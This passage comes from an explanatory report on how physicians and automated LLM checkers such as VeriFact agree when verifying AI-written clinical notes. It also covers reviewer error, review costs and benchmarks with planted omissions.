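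For a safety review, the last column of the table is more useful than either coefficient. It requires only the number of notes that both physicians flagged and the number that one of them flagged, which any study with two readers has.

### Agreement in other studies

Physicians also disagree when errors are common. Basu (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure*, tested language models on questions that clinicians had asked about real patient records. Three physicians independently judged 79 of the answers, with a Fleiss kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.566. Kappas for the individual pairs ranged from 0.542 to 0.613, so the disagreement did not come from one outlier. Only about a quarter of the models' answers in the main experiment were correct, so neither verdict was rare and kappa is a fair measure here. At that rate of correct answers,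 a kappa of 0.566 corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 84%, close to the VeriFact figures.

Physicians can find it even harder to agree on which errors matter. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* describes an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists decided which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful. They had the same guidelines and transcripts but reached only slight to fair agreement. The auditor's measured accuracy therefore depended on which urologist's judgments were used as the reference standard.

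Reviewers disagreed about the quality of clinical notes before language models wrote them. The PDQI-9 is a nine-item scale for rating qualities of a note such as accuracy, thoroughness and organization. Fox and colleagues recount a 2017 study by Walker and colleagues in which 220 emergency-department notes were each rated twice. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and the scores depended more on the rater than on the note.

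The PDQI-9 is still used in modified form. NEJM Clinician describes a study led by the Veterans Health Administration, the US health service for former soldiers, in which six blinded raters used it to score each note from 11 AI scribes and from human clinicians. Averaging several raters' scores reduces noise. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of k raters whose scores correlate at r has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r at 0.07, six raters would reach a reliability of 0.31, and 53 would be needed to reach 0.8. The modified scale may well have performed better than the original did in 2017, but a study that relies on it needs to report how well its own raters agreed.

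### How reader error distorts a sampled rate

If physicians have a sensitivity Se and a specificity Sp, and the true share of faulty notes is p, the share they will report is, on average,

p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Suppose 5% of notes are faulty, and a physician catches 80% of the faulty notes but wrongly faults 2% of the sound ones. The physician would report an error rate of 5.9%, because false alarms add 1.9 points and missed errors subtract only 1. A second physician who catches 60% of the faulty notes and wrongly faults 1% of the sound ones would report 4.0%. The first physician's rate would be nearly 50% higher than the second's, although both reviewed the same notes.

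A larger sample doesn't correct this distortion. If the first physician read 10,000 notes, the confidence interval would run from 5.4% to 6.4% and exclude the true rate of 5%. The distortion also grows as the scribe improves. At a true rate of 1%, the same physician would report 2.8%, most of it false alarms. If the scribe made no errors, the physician would still report 2%.

Small error rates on single claims add up to a large error rate on whole outputs. The AI-written summaries in VeriFact had a median of 28 claims. If a reviewer wrongly faults 1% of correct claims, and these errors are independent, a faultless summary of that length has a 25% chance of being counted as faulty.

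Missed errors also weaken the guarantee from a clean sample. By the rule of three, 300 clean notes give an upper limit of 1% on the error rate. If physicians catch only 80% of faulty notes (a sensitivity of 80%), the limit rises to 1.25%, and if they catch only 50%, it rises to 2%. Researchers can measure this sensitivity directly by planting known errors. They can't measure it from agreement between physicians, because two physicians who miss the same error are counted as agreeing.

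### What a second reader repairs

A second reader helps only if there is a rule for combining the verdicts. The rates below hold if 5% of notes are faulty and every reader errs independently, with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity.

| Rule | Faulty notes caught | Sound notes wrongly faulted | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 80% | 2.0% | 5.9% |
| Fault the note if either of two readers does | 96% | 4.0% | 8.6% |
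| Fault the note only if both do | 64% | 0.04% | 3.2% |
| Two readers, with a third to settle disagreements | 90% | 0.1% | 4.6% |

The last rule comes closest to the true 5%. It gives the same result as a majority vote among three readers but needs 2.05 readings per note instead of 3, because the two readers would disagree on only about 5% of notes. This saving mostly disappears when readers judge single claims. Any two VeriFact clinicians disagreed on 11.5% of the AI-written claims, or about three of the 28 in a typical summary, so an adjudicator would have to settle at least one claim in nearly every summary.

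The weak assumption is that readers miss errors independently. If 10% of errors concern a fact so deep in a long record that no reader finds it, adding readers cannot raise sensitivity above 90%. An adjudicator who sees only the disputed items won't find these errors either, because both readers missed them.

Adjudication also can't correct a bias that all the readers share. If a hospital's physicians all consider a missing allergy too minor to count, a third colleague from the same hospital will probably agree. The resulting reference standard would be consistent, but it would still understate the error rate for anyone who thinks a missing allergy is serious.

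Voting works when each reader has seen the evidence and sometimes misjudges it. But when the task is to find a passage in a long record, a reader who finds it should outweigh two who don't. If one reader objects, it would be better to show the others that reader's evidence and ask them again, though they might then defer to the objector.

### Clinical ambiguity or noise

If physicians disagree because of random error, more reviewers and closer attention will bring their verdicts together. But if they disagree because the cases are ambiguous, a majority verdict hides a real difference of opinion, and the error rate should be reported as a range.

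One claim in the VeriFact data is ambiguous: "Taking Ambien instead of methadone led to the patient's altered mental state." A nurse had recorded that the patient took Ambien, a sleeping pill, in place of his methadone. Two physicians attributed his confusion to infection, though one called it only the likely cause, and one note added that his pain medicines at home might have complicated matters. A careful reader could defend "supported", based on the nurse's note, or "not supported", based on the physicians' notes, and closer reading would not settle the question.

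The agreement figures are also some evidence that ambiguity contributes to disagreement. The same 25 clinicians agreed on 88.5% of AI-written claims and 66.6% of human-written sentences. They saw both kinds of statement in the same interface without knowing where they came from, so carelessness alone is unlikely to explain the gap, and much of it must come from the statements themselves.

One reason to attribute the disagreement to noise is that most claims in a discharge summary are simple. They state, for example, that a patient received antibiotics or that surgeons placed a stent, and the record either supports them or doesn't. A clinician who spends 65 hours searching PDFs will sometimes miss the relevant line. The emergency-department ratings also suggest noise, because ambiguity in the notes doesn't easily explain a correlation as low as 0.07. If some notes had been clearly good and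 others clearly bad, two attentive raters should have noticed.

Written rules reduce disagreement, which fits both explanations. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, two language models grading the severity of errors without a rubric reached a kappa of 0.177. With a written rubric, a different pair of models, grading a larger set of items, reached 0.662. Two clinicians later applied the rubric to separate sets of findings. Of their 32 grades, 25 matched the existing grades and the other seven were one grade away. According to Fox and colleagues, the physician author graded four findings as more severe than the rubric grade and none as less severe, while the independent clinician tended to give less severe grades.

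A rubric may reduce disagreement because it sets one standard where more than one is reasonable. Basu had two clinicians review 100 verdicts, one using a lenient criterion and the other a strict one. Both could apply their criteria perfectly and still report different error rates.

Chung and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may differ in how they search, how they interpret what they find, and what threshold they apply for each label. Differences in searching are noise, and showing every reader the same passages would remove most of them. Differences in interpretation often reflect genuine clinical ambiguity, and differences in threshold reflect choices about the review standard. Giving the same physicians the same items again a few weeks later could help separate noise from real differences of view. Verdicts that changed would indicate noise, while disagreement between physicians who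 each repeated their verdicts would indicate different views. On present evidence, noise probably accounts for much of the disagreement about plain facts, and ambiguity for much of the disagreement about causes, severity and what a note should include.

### The cost in hours

At 2.4 minutes a claim, one clinician needs 68 minutes to check an AI-written summary with 28 claims this closely. That includes time spent searching an intensive-care record, and checking a visit note against a transcript should be faster.

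In a study by Asgari and colleagues, 50 doctors used a review platform called CREOLA to label 12,999 sentences from visit notes, the largest annotation of its kind according to Fox and colleagues. The doctors had to check each note against its transcript. Notes averaged 29 sentences and transcripts 110. Assuming ten seconds per sentence, one note takes 23 minutes to review. Two doctors per note would then need about 350 hours for all 450 notes, not counting time to settle disagreements.

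The next table applies these times to a hypothetical mid-sized hospital that produces 15,000 discharge summaries and 120,000 visit notes a year. The assumptions are that about 5% of outputs are faulty and one physician reads each output.

| Goal | Discharge summaries, 68 minutes each | Visit notes, 23 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of 2 points (456 outputs) | 520 hours | 180 hours |
| Margin of 1 point (1,825 outputs) | 2,070 hours | 700 hours |
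| Every output for a year | 17,000 hours | 46,300 hours |

Reading every output would take about 63,000 hours, or a year's work for about 37 physicians at 1,700 hours each. Having two physicians read each output would require about 75, and few hospitals could spare that many. Reviewing enough discharge summaries to get a 1-point margin of error for those documents alone would take more than one full-time physician for a year.

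Hospitals can reduce review time by asking a narrower question. The British Columbia cancer registry's experts needed at most a minute per pathology report because they gave one yes-or-no verdict on each. Estimating the share of faulty claims instead of faulty summaries also helps, because each summary then supplies 28 verdicts instead of one. If 5% of claims are wrong and verdicts within a summary have a correlation of 0.05, a margin of error of 1 percentage point requires about 4,290 claims from 153 summaries, or 174 hours of reading. The hospital would learn how often claims are wrong, but would have a much less precise estimate of how many patients leave with a faulty summary.

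## How well automated checkers match physicians

Few hospitals could spare enough physicians to check every output by hand, so software is attractive if its verdicts are good enough. Researchers usually test those verdicts by measuring how often they agree with physicians'. Following one claim from a discharge summary through VeriFact, the best-documented checker, shows how it reaches a verdict and where it can go wrong.

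### One claim through VeriFact

The ambiguous claim from the previous section was that taking Ambien instead of methadone led to a patient's altered mental state. To extract it, VeriFact first split the summary into passages of up to about 100 words, breaking where the subject seemed to change. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, then rewrote each passage as simple statements of one point each.

Extracting claims sometimes produces nonsense. Chung and colleagues describe a summary that listed several tests, including CT scans and a transthoracic echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart), and said they showed no sign of three conditions. One of the extracted claims was "The transthoracic echocardiogram showed no evidence of orbital cellulitis." Orbital cellulitis is an infection around the eye, which a heart scan can't detect. A physician reading the original sentence would match each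 test to the right condition, but the extracted claim matches the heart scan to the wrong one, so checking that claim doesn't test whether the summary is accurate.

The same model splits the patient's earlier notes into facts and stores them in a database. The typical patient in the study had 25 notes averaging about 375 words. A mistake in extracting these facts is harder to notice because the checker treats every stored fact as true.

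VeriFact then searches for facts relevant to the claim in two ways. In the first search, an embedding model turns the claim and each fact into lists of numbers, which are close together when the texts mean similar things. The second search compares the words themselves. VeriFact merges the results and removes duplicates, which are common because clinicians copy and paste. A reranking model then processes the claim together with each remaining fact and scores the fact's relevance. The highest-scoring facts go to the LLM judge.

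The number of facts that reach the judge affects agreement more than any other setting. The checker matched the clinicians' majority verdict on 70.9% of AI-written claims with 5 facts per claim, 77.3% with 10, 85.3% with 25 and 88.8% with 50. Agreement was still rising at 50, the most the team's hardware could handle. If the search misses the relevant fact, a true claim looks unsupported, so many of the extra disagreements with fewer facts were probably false alarms. A poor search can also hide an error, for example if the only note that contradicts a claim ranks 51st and never reaches the judge.

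The order of the facts changed the judge's verdict on the Ambien claim, which should not happen even when a claim is ambiguous. A simpler search without reranking found seven distinct facts. When the software listed them by relevance, the judge answered "not supported" and cited the physicians' view that infection was to blame. When it listed the same facts by date, the judge answered "supported" and cited the nurse's note about the Ambien.

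Chung and colleagues concluded that the order of the facts did not affect the judge, because no format was consistently better. However, their results for AI-written claims suggest some effect. In the best setup, agreement was 88.8% with the facts in date order and 86.0% in order of relevance.

### Claims that never reach the judge

A checker can't assess a claim that the splitting step has dropped, so an audit covers every claim only if that step finds them all. In *FactEHR*, Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024) had four language models split the same 2,168 clinical notes from three hospital systems into individual facts. For discharge summaries, OpenAI's o1-mini produced 1.55 facts per sentence, while the small open model Llama 3 8B produced 0.60. Llama 3 extracted nothing from about 80% of the sentences in discharge summaries and progress notes.

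The choice of model can therefore change the reported error rate for the same text. Suppose a 40-sentence summary contains one wrong fact and both models extract it. At those rates, o1-mini would produce 62 claims and an error rate of 1.6%, while Llama 3 would produce 24 claims and an error rate of 4.2%.

Extracting more facts didn't guarantee completeness. Medical experts examined 20 of the sets of extracted facts and found only one that captured everything in the note. Some long notes yielded more than 200 facts and still had content missing. The facts the larger models extracted were mostly accurate. The experts judged all of GPT-4o's facts correct, compared with 45% of Llama 3's.

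Munnangi and colleagues also estimated how much of each note the extracted facts covered, weighting sentences by how much information they contained. GPT-4o's facts covered 86.9% of the content of discharge summaries, so a checker built on them would leave about an eighth unchecked. The study used 2024 models and mostly terse notes written by human clinicians. AI-written summaries are easier to split into facts because they use full sentences, and newer models probably miss less, but a hospital would need to measure coverage for its own checker.

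The study also tested the judging step. Seven annotators, ranging from medical students to board-certified physicians, judged whether the first text fully implied the second in 1,036 pairs. GPT-4o accepted 96% of the pairs that the annotators accepted. However, the annotators rejected 14% of the pairs that GPT-4o accepted, which are mistakes a checker would let through.

### VeriFact's agreement figures

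The January 2025 VeriFact preprint reported that VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' majority verdict on up to 92.7% of statements, while individual clinicians agreed with each other on at most 88.5%. It concluded that VeriFact probably checks facts better than the average clinician. The final paper appeared in *NEJM AI* in December 2025. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) cites its result as 93.2%. According to Chung and colleagues' 2026 dataset release, the final study compared judges from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

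The checker compares less favorably with clinicians in the preprint's breakdown by type of text. The checker's figures below are for its best setup on each type. The last row merges "not supported" and "not addressed" into one label.

| Agreement | AI-written claims | AI-written sentences | Human-written claims | Human-written sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between two clinicians | 88.5% | 84.7% | 73.3% | 66.6% |
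| Checker and majority verdict, three labels | 88.8% | 92.7% | 65% | 67% |
| Checker and majority verdict, two labels | 89.3% | 92.8% | 79.2% | 78.5% |

The 92.7% figure is for sentences and the 88.5% figure is for claims, so the two are not directly comparable. The checker does much better than the clinicians on AI-written sentences and about as well as they do on AI-written claims.

Even that comparison favours the checker, because a majority verdict removes many individual slips and is easier to match than one colleague's opinion. When three clinicians split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, but only one clinician departs from the majority. If nearly all disagreements were splits like this, a pairwise disagreement of 11.5% means that each clinician departed from the majority on about 6% of AI-written claims. A typical clinician would then have matched the majority on about 94%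 of claims, compared with 88.8% for the checker, and on about 92% of sentences, compared with 92.7% for the checker. The clinicians' estimates are somewhat high because each clinician's vote helped form the majority. The checker also had an advantage, because its figures come from the best of 72 setups, chosen using the same 100 patients.

Agreement was lower on human-written text, where the checker tended to label claims "not supported" when clinicians had labeled them "not addressed". This also matters for AI drafts, because clinicians edit them and add what they know from seeing the patient. Chung and colleagues expect such editing to lower agreement on claims from 88.8% toward 79.2%.

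### Catching the unsupported claims

A checker could score well on VeriFact's data without finding any errors. Clinicians agreed with each other on 88.5% of AI-written claims, with an AC1 of 0.88. Together, these figures imply that 91% to 94% of their labels were "supported". A checker that approved every claim would therefore agree with a randomly chosen clinician at that rate, which is higher than the rate at which two clinicians agreed.

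A hospital judging a safety check needs to know its sensitivity and positive predictive value for unsupported claims. The preprint plots both for each label, but its main result is overall agreement. The data in its tables also set an upper limit on both measures.

With the two negative labels merged, the checker and the clinicians' majority verdict agreed on 89.3% of AI-written claims, with an AC1 of 0.88. The AC1 formula implies that the average of their two flag rates was at most about 8%, allowing for rounding. Only one side flagged each of the 10.7% of claims they disagreed on, so those claims account for just over 5 points of that average. Both sides therefore flagged at most about 2.7% of claims.

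The checker's sensitivity (the share of clinician-rejected claims it caught) and positive predictive value (the share of its flags that were correct) can't both have been above about one third. If either was 80%, the other was at most 21%. For AI-written sentences, rounding allows a wider range of values, so the corresponding limit is about 59%.

These limits apply to one setup in the preprint, which used a compressed open model from 2024 as the judge. A stronger judge may do much better, but an increase in overall agreement from 92.7% to 93.2% would not show that it does.

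### Other validation studies

Other researchers have given LLM judges different tasks:

- Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, tested a judge on 1,285 exchanges between surgical patients and an AI assistant at the Mayo Clinic.
- Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2026), in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, asked a jury of ten language models whether discharge summaries contained particular facts that physicians had chosen in advance.
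- Croxford and colleagues had a model score summaries of patient records on the PDSQI-9, a scale with nine quality attributes. Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Authority*, review the results.
- Pakull and colleagues tested six open models on German hospital documents. The tasks included finding errors in letters to cancer patients.

| Study | Reference standard | Agreement | Share of errors caught |
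|---|---|---|---|
| Collaco and colleagues | Two physicians, with disagreements settled by discussion | 93.1%, kappa 0.852 | 90% (322 of 357) |
| Grolleau and colleagues | Majority of seven physicians | Kappa 0.81 and 0.75 for two sets of summaries | Not the headline measure |
| Croxford and colleagues | Clinicians' scores | Intraclass correlation 0.818 | Not applicable to quality scores |
| Pakull and colleagues, patient letters | Expert consensus | AC1 from 0.52 to 0.88 | From 13% to 90% |

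#### Answers to surgical patients

Collaco and colleagues provide the strongest evidence in favour of a judge. They refined its instructions on 132 simulated questions and then froze them before testing it on real ones. Physicians considered 357 of the 1,285 answers wrong, or 28%, so a judge that approved everything would have been right only 72% of the time. The actual judge flagged 372 answers, of which 322 were wrong, giving a positive predictive value of 87%. (The study treats a correct answer as the positive result, so it reports the judge's 90% sensitivity to wrong answers as specificity.)

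The judge missed 35 wrong answers and flagged 50 good ones. Because so many answers were wrong, these errors nearly cancelled out, and the judge's estimate of the assistant's accuracy (71.1%) was close to the physicians' (72.2%). If only 5% of answers were wrong and the judge kept the same sensitivity and specificity, it would flag 9.6% of answers, and fewer than half of those flags would be correct.

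The team also examined the 50 good answers that the judge had flagged. It flagged half of them because the answer, though relevant, didn't address the patient's exact question, such as when something should happen. It flagged ten for a generic or overcautious instruction to seek emergency care. The judge applied a stricter standard than the physicians did, and some hospitals might prefer it.

The judge also had an easier task in some ways than checking a long summary, because it gave one verdict per answer and was given the relevant guidance. The 1,285 exchanges came from only 112 patients, and the confidence intervals don't account for this clustering.

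#### Facts chosen in advance

Grolleau and colleagues had physicians pick three facts that a good summary of each patient's case must include, such as a new diagnosis or an essential follow-up, for a total of 90 facts across 30 patients. Ten models and seven physicians then voted on whether each summary contained its three facts. The list gives the models something definite to look for, but they can't detect the omission of a fact that isn't on it.

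For one set of AI summaries, the jury's kappa with the physicians' majority was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.92). The physicians averaged 0.67, each compared with the majority of the other six. This comparison is fairer than VeriFact's because the jury and the physicians were both compared with a majority verdict, and no physician's own vote counted toward that majority. The summaries contained about two thirds of the facts, so neither answer was rare enough to explain the high kappa.

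The second set provides weaker evidence. The jury's kappa was 0.75, about 0.02 higher than a single physician's. The interval for the difference ran from 0.11 lower to 0.15 higher, so it included shortfalls larger than the 0.10 the researchers had allowed for calling the jury "non-inferior". They still reported strong statistical evidence of non-inferiority (P < 0.001), which is hard to reconcile with that interval.

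#### Scores for whole summaries

Croxford and colleagues' automated judge is the clearest example of how much time software can save. According to *Artificial Authority*, it scored a summary in 22 seconds, while physicians took about 10 minutes. At those rates, 10,000 summaries would take 61 hours of computing or about 1,667 hours of physicians' time.

An intraclass correlation of 0.818 means the judge's scores were close to the clinicians' relative to how much scores varied between summaries. The median difference was zero. This agreement could be enough to compare two AI products, but it doesn't show whether the judge would detect a wrong dose. An otherwise excellent summary with one dangerous error might lose a point or two for accuracy and still score well on the other eight attributes.

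#### Six judges on German documents

In the patient letters, Pakull and colleagues found that the share of errors the judges caught ranged from 13% to 90%, depending mostly on the model. MedGemma, a model trained for medical use, caught the smallest share. Under the same instructions, a version of one model that reasons before answering raised fewer false alarms than the ordinary version, but caught 62% of errors instead of 90%.

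The judge with the highest sensitivity had the lowest AC1, at 0.52, while the median AC1 was about 0.84. A hospital that chose its checker by this measure of agreement would have rejected the one that found the most errors. That might have been reasonable, because a checker that raises too many false alarms is hard to use, but AC1 alone doesn't show the trade-off between missed errors and false alarms.

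The judges did worse when choosing the better of two discharge summaries. Swapping the order of the summaries changed the winner in 17% to 34% of comparisons, depending on the model. All six judges changed their choice toward the AI-written summary more often than toward the human-written one. In a simulation in which a judge replaced the expert panel, 41.7% of the winners changed and 10.2% of clinical errors went unnoticed. Pakull and colleagues conclude that such judges are not a safe substitute for experts.

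The researchers used open models because European privacy law restricts sending patient data to outside servers, so their results may not apply to the strongest commercial models. The results do show that validating one model as a judge is poor evidence that another will be reliable. With the same documents and instructions, changing the model could turn a useful error detector into one that missed most errors.

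### What agreement cannot establish

A checker's score can be no more accurate than the reference standard. If the clinicians' majority verdict is wrong on 3% of claims, a perfect checker would score 97%, while a checker that matched every majority verdict, including the wrong ones, would score 100%. If VeriFact found a contradicting note that two of the three clinicians had missed, its correct flag would count as a false alarm in the study.

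This affects the limits on VeriFact's sensitivity and positive predictive value, because some of the flags counted as wrong may mark real errors. To find out, physicians could recheck every claim on which the checker and the majority disagree, with the retrieved facts in front of them. They would also need to recheck some claims on which both sides agreed, because rechecking only the disagreements could only raise the checker's score.

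Agreement between clinicians and a checker also can't reveal mistakes in the record. In VeriFact, both worked from the same notes, so both could accept a claim that repeated a mistaken diagnosis. A later correction may not solve the problem, because the old note stays in the database and the search can still retrieve it.

Missing records can cause a checker to flag true statements. If a summary correctly mentions something from a clinic visit that the notes don't cover, both the clinicians and the checker should label it "not addressed". High agreement therefore shows that the checker's labels match clinicians' judgments of the available notes, but not that the statements it flags are false.

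A judge may also make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the text. In the VeriFact preprint, Llama 3.1 70B wrote the summaries, split them into claims, split the record into facts and judged whether the facts supported the claims. Suppose it misread "MS" in a cardiology note as multiple sclerosis, when the physician meant mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. The summary would contain the wrong disease, and if the database of facts did too, the judge would find the claim supported. Collaco and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for both their assistant and their judge, and they acknowledge that this may have affected the results.

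Physicians who read the original notes can catch such errors, so a validation study will count at least some of them as misses. But the measured sensitivity may not hold at a hospital that uses a different writing model, since a judge could be worse at finding its own mistakes than another model's. Running judges from several model families on the same claims would help measure this. The 2026 VeriFact data already include verdicts from four families, although Llama wrote the summaries and split them into claims.

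### The case for a checker that is only average

Developers can accept much of this and still argue that their software is useful, because clinicians also miss errors and can review only a sample. A checker that was as good as an average clinician but checked everything would be a large improvement on current practice. Chung and colleagues argue that clinicians' vigilance alone can't keep AI-written text accurate, because subtle errors are too hard to find in a long record. They conclude in *NEJM AI*, as quoted in CAP Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude for Healthcare*, that VeriFact "can help clinicians verify facts in documents drafted by LLMs" before the text enters the record.

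The argument for automated checking is strong when the aim is to find errors. Suppose 500 of 10,000 outputs are faulty and a checker performs as well as Collaco and colleagues' judge. It would flag about 963 outputs, 451 of them faulty. Physicians who read the flagged outputs could correct all 451, but they would find only about 48 faulty outputs in a random sample of the same size. Even a checker that caught only 13% of errors would find more than a review of 2% of outputs, provided it raised few enough false alarms for someone to read everything it flagged.

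False alarms could also undo the benefit of automated checking. VeriFact's best setup disagreed with the majority on 10.7% of AI-written claims, or about three in a typical 28-claim summary. If most of those were false alarms, a clinician would have to investigate two or three correct statements in nearly every summary, and might soon start ignoring the flags. A clinician might also read unflagged text less carefully, a form of automation bias that Collaco and colleagues warn about. Their judge evaluated past exchanges and had no influence on care, so the study couldn't measure either effect.

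VeriFact matched individual clinicians in overall agreement, but most of that agreement comes from approving true claims. To show that it finds errors as well as an average clinician does, researchers would have to give both the same text containing known errors.

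## Experiments with planted errors

When researchers plant errors in a text, they know where each one is and can count how many a reviewer finds. If a physician finds 30 of 50 planted errors, that physician's sensitivity to errors of this kind is 60%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 45% to 74%. Agreement studies can't measure this sensitivity, because they don't count errors that every reader missed. The test also needs error-free texts, because a reviewer who flagged everything would find all 50 errors.

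Planting errors makes a test less realistic. Researchers can plant only the errors they think of, and those may be easier or harder to spot than the ones an AI scribe makes. Planted errors are also usually more common than real ones, and physicians who know they are in an experiment may read more carefully than they do at work. The method has been most useful for omissions, which are often the most common scribe error and which a claim-by-claim check isn't built to find. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, ran eight standard consultations through seven commercial scribes, and omissions dominated the errors.

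### Removing one fact from a note

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the August 2026 companion to the scribe census by Fox and colleagues, introduced a benchmark of 500 pairs of notes, each made up of a clean note and a copy with one known error. The paper's researchers work at Composo, a company that sells evaluation software. The error is an omitted fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the other 202. The main results use 495 pairs, including 293 with omissions. The consultations behind the notes were all acted, simulated or invented.

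The team could not use clinicians' own notes as the clean versions. Language models audited 98 reference notes from two public collections and found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every note. The average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The team therefore had a model list the facts in each transcript, had other models check the list, and repaired the note to match it. In a blind test on consultations written for the study, the same method recovered 646 of the 650 facts that the human authors had listed.

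Deleting a fact was also difficult because clinical notes repeat information. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed the checks. Most of the others failed because the fact remained in some form or the note no longer read naturally. The team also built pairs that deliberately leave some or all of the fact in the note. Of the 293 omissions, 150 are complete, 86 leave a fragment of the fact, and 57 leave a full restatement elsewhere in the note.

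### Pairs of notes and single notes

The team tested eight designs for an LLM judge, one for each combination of three choices. The judge either checked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also checked whether anything important was missing. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. It judged each note either once or eight times, with the eight results combined.

The first measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the faulty note below its error-free version, with ties counting half. A judge that guesses gets 0.5. The best design for omissions scored the faulty note lower in 43% of pairs and tied in 41%, or about 0.63.

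The second measure is harder and closer to clinical use, where there is no clean version of the note for comparison and the judge either flags the note or doesn't. A judge might give a faulty note 8 and its clean version 9, which counts as a success on the paired measure. But if clean notes from other consultations also score 8, no cutoff will separate the faulty note from them.

| What the judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired, added or altered content | Paired, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
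|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
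| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The designs in the first four rows did not include checks for omissions, so their failure to find them is unsurprising. The last four rows are a fairer test, and the judges there scored only 0.54 to 0.63. The two judges that flagged about 40% of the notes with omissions also flagged nearly a third of the clean notes.

Rewording the instructions did little. The prompt for Composo's production judge included the line "omissions are NOT errors", and deleting it did not help. Adding an instruction to report significant omissions raised the share of notes with omissions that the judge flagged to 25.6%, but it also flagged 12.1% of clean notes. The team also used an optimizer called GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. No gain in its main trial held up when tested on unseen consultations.

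These judges all came from one model family and answered without reasoning to keep costs low, and both restrictions affect the results. With extensive reasoning, the single-call scored judge improved from 0.57 to 0.67 on a subset of pairs. A Gemini model given the same prompt was a weak but usable detector, flagging 19.9% of notes with omissions and only 2.1% of clean ones. The Gemini model still did far better on added and altered content (0.96) than on omissions (0.68), so the gap between these error types seems to hold more generally than the near-chance results do.

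AbsenceBench, a 2025 test outside medicine, supports the idea that models miss omissions because there is no text to examine. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes how models compared an original text with an edited copy. They found insertions well but were much worse at finding deletions. Marking the location of each deletion closed much of that gap, but adding such markers to a clinical note would require already knowing what is missing.

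### Listing the facts first

The repair is to turn the open question "is anything missing?" into a series of specific ones. The stepwise version works as follows:

1. A model reads the transcript, without the note, and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. A second model removes duplicates and facts the transcript doesn't support, and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
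3. The judge looks for each fact in the note, and the software takes a second look at any that seem absent.
4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

For the sore-throat note, the flag would name the missing penicillin reaction.

The stepwise checker flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the clean notes. It caught 39.7% of the omissions graded critical.

The rule about critical facts, applied in the last step, caught more omissions than flagging notes that contain a low share of the listed facts. One missing fact among 38 barely changes that share, which averaged 95.3% in clean notes and 92.9% in notes with an omission. On a held-out subset, with the false-alarm rate fixed at 2.1%, the rule caught 20.6% of omissions, while flagging by share caught 7.6%. Extending the rule to supporting facts raised detection to 59.0% on the full set but flagged 35.7%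 of clean notes, because good notes routinely leave such details out.

The single-prompt version used a prompt from the optimizer that told the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check each one. This helped little until the team let the model reason at length. With longer reasoning, the judge gave most clean notes a perfect 10, so the team flagged any note that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs. This caught 36.9% of notes with omissions, including 58.9% of those with critical omissions, and flagged 6.2% of clean notes.

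| | Stepwise version | Single-prompt version |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with omissions flagged | 24.6% (72 of 293) | 36.9% (108 of 293) |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% (3 of 112) | 6.2% (7 of 112) |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |

The false-alarm rates are based on three and seven notes, so the difference between them is uncertain. The team also chose both flagging rules after seeing some of the results. In practice, the kind of flag the reviewer receives may matter as much as the detection rate. A reviewer can check in seconds whether a note mentions a particular allergy, but has to reread the whole transcript to check a score of 9.

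Part of the improvement comes from having a list and part from judging each fact separately. When the team gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, paired discrimination on the held-out subset rose from 0.57 to 0.63. With separate verdicts on the facts in a similar list, it reached 0.79.

The benchmark may favor the stepwise checker, because the checker lists facts in much the same way as the team did when building the benchmark. A cruder fact-listing method with its own prompts scored about as well on the same pairs, which suggests that the advantage doesn't depend on shared wording. A physician also sided with the stepwise checker on all ten notes where it and the best ordinary judge disagreed, but that physician co-wrote the study. No independent clinician has confirmed that the planted omissions are documentation errors rather than details a good note could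 leave out.

The stepwise checker is also poor at finding invented content, because adding a false statement to a note doesn't remove any fact from the list. Its paired discrimination on added and altered facts was 0.66, below all eight ordinary designs. A clinic that used it would still need a claim-by-claim check.

### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

Both versions failed when the note restated the missing fact somewhere else. The stepwise checker flagged none of these 57 notes, and the single-prompt version flagged four.

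It is debatable whether these notes are faulty. If an examination finding is missing from the examination section but the doctor's assessment still mentions it, someone who reads the whole note will learn of it. But in 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full collection, the surviving mention was under a different heading. A prescriber who looks only at the allergy list won't see an allergy that is recorded in the plan but missing from the list. The researchers suggest checking each section separately, which would treat the problem as misplaced information.

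### The same checkers on real notes

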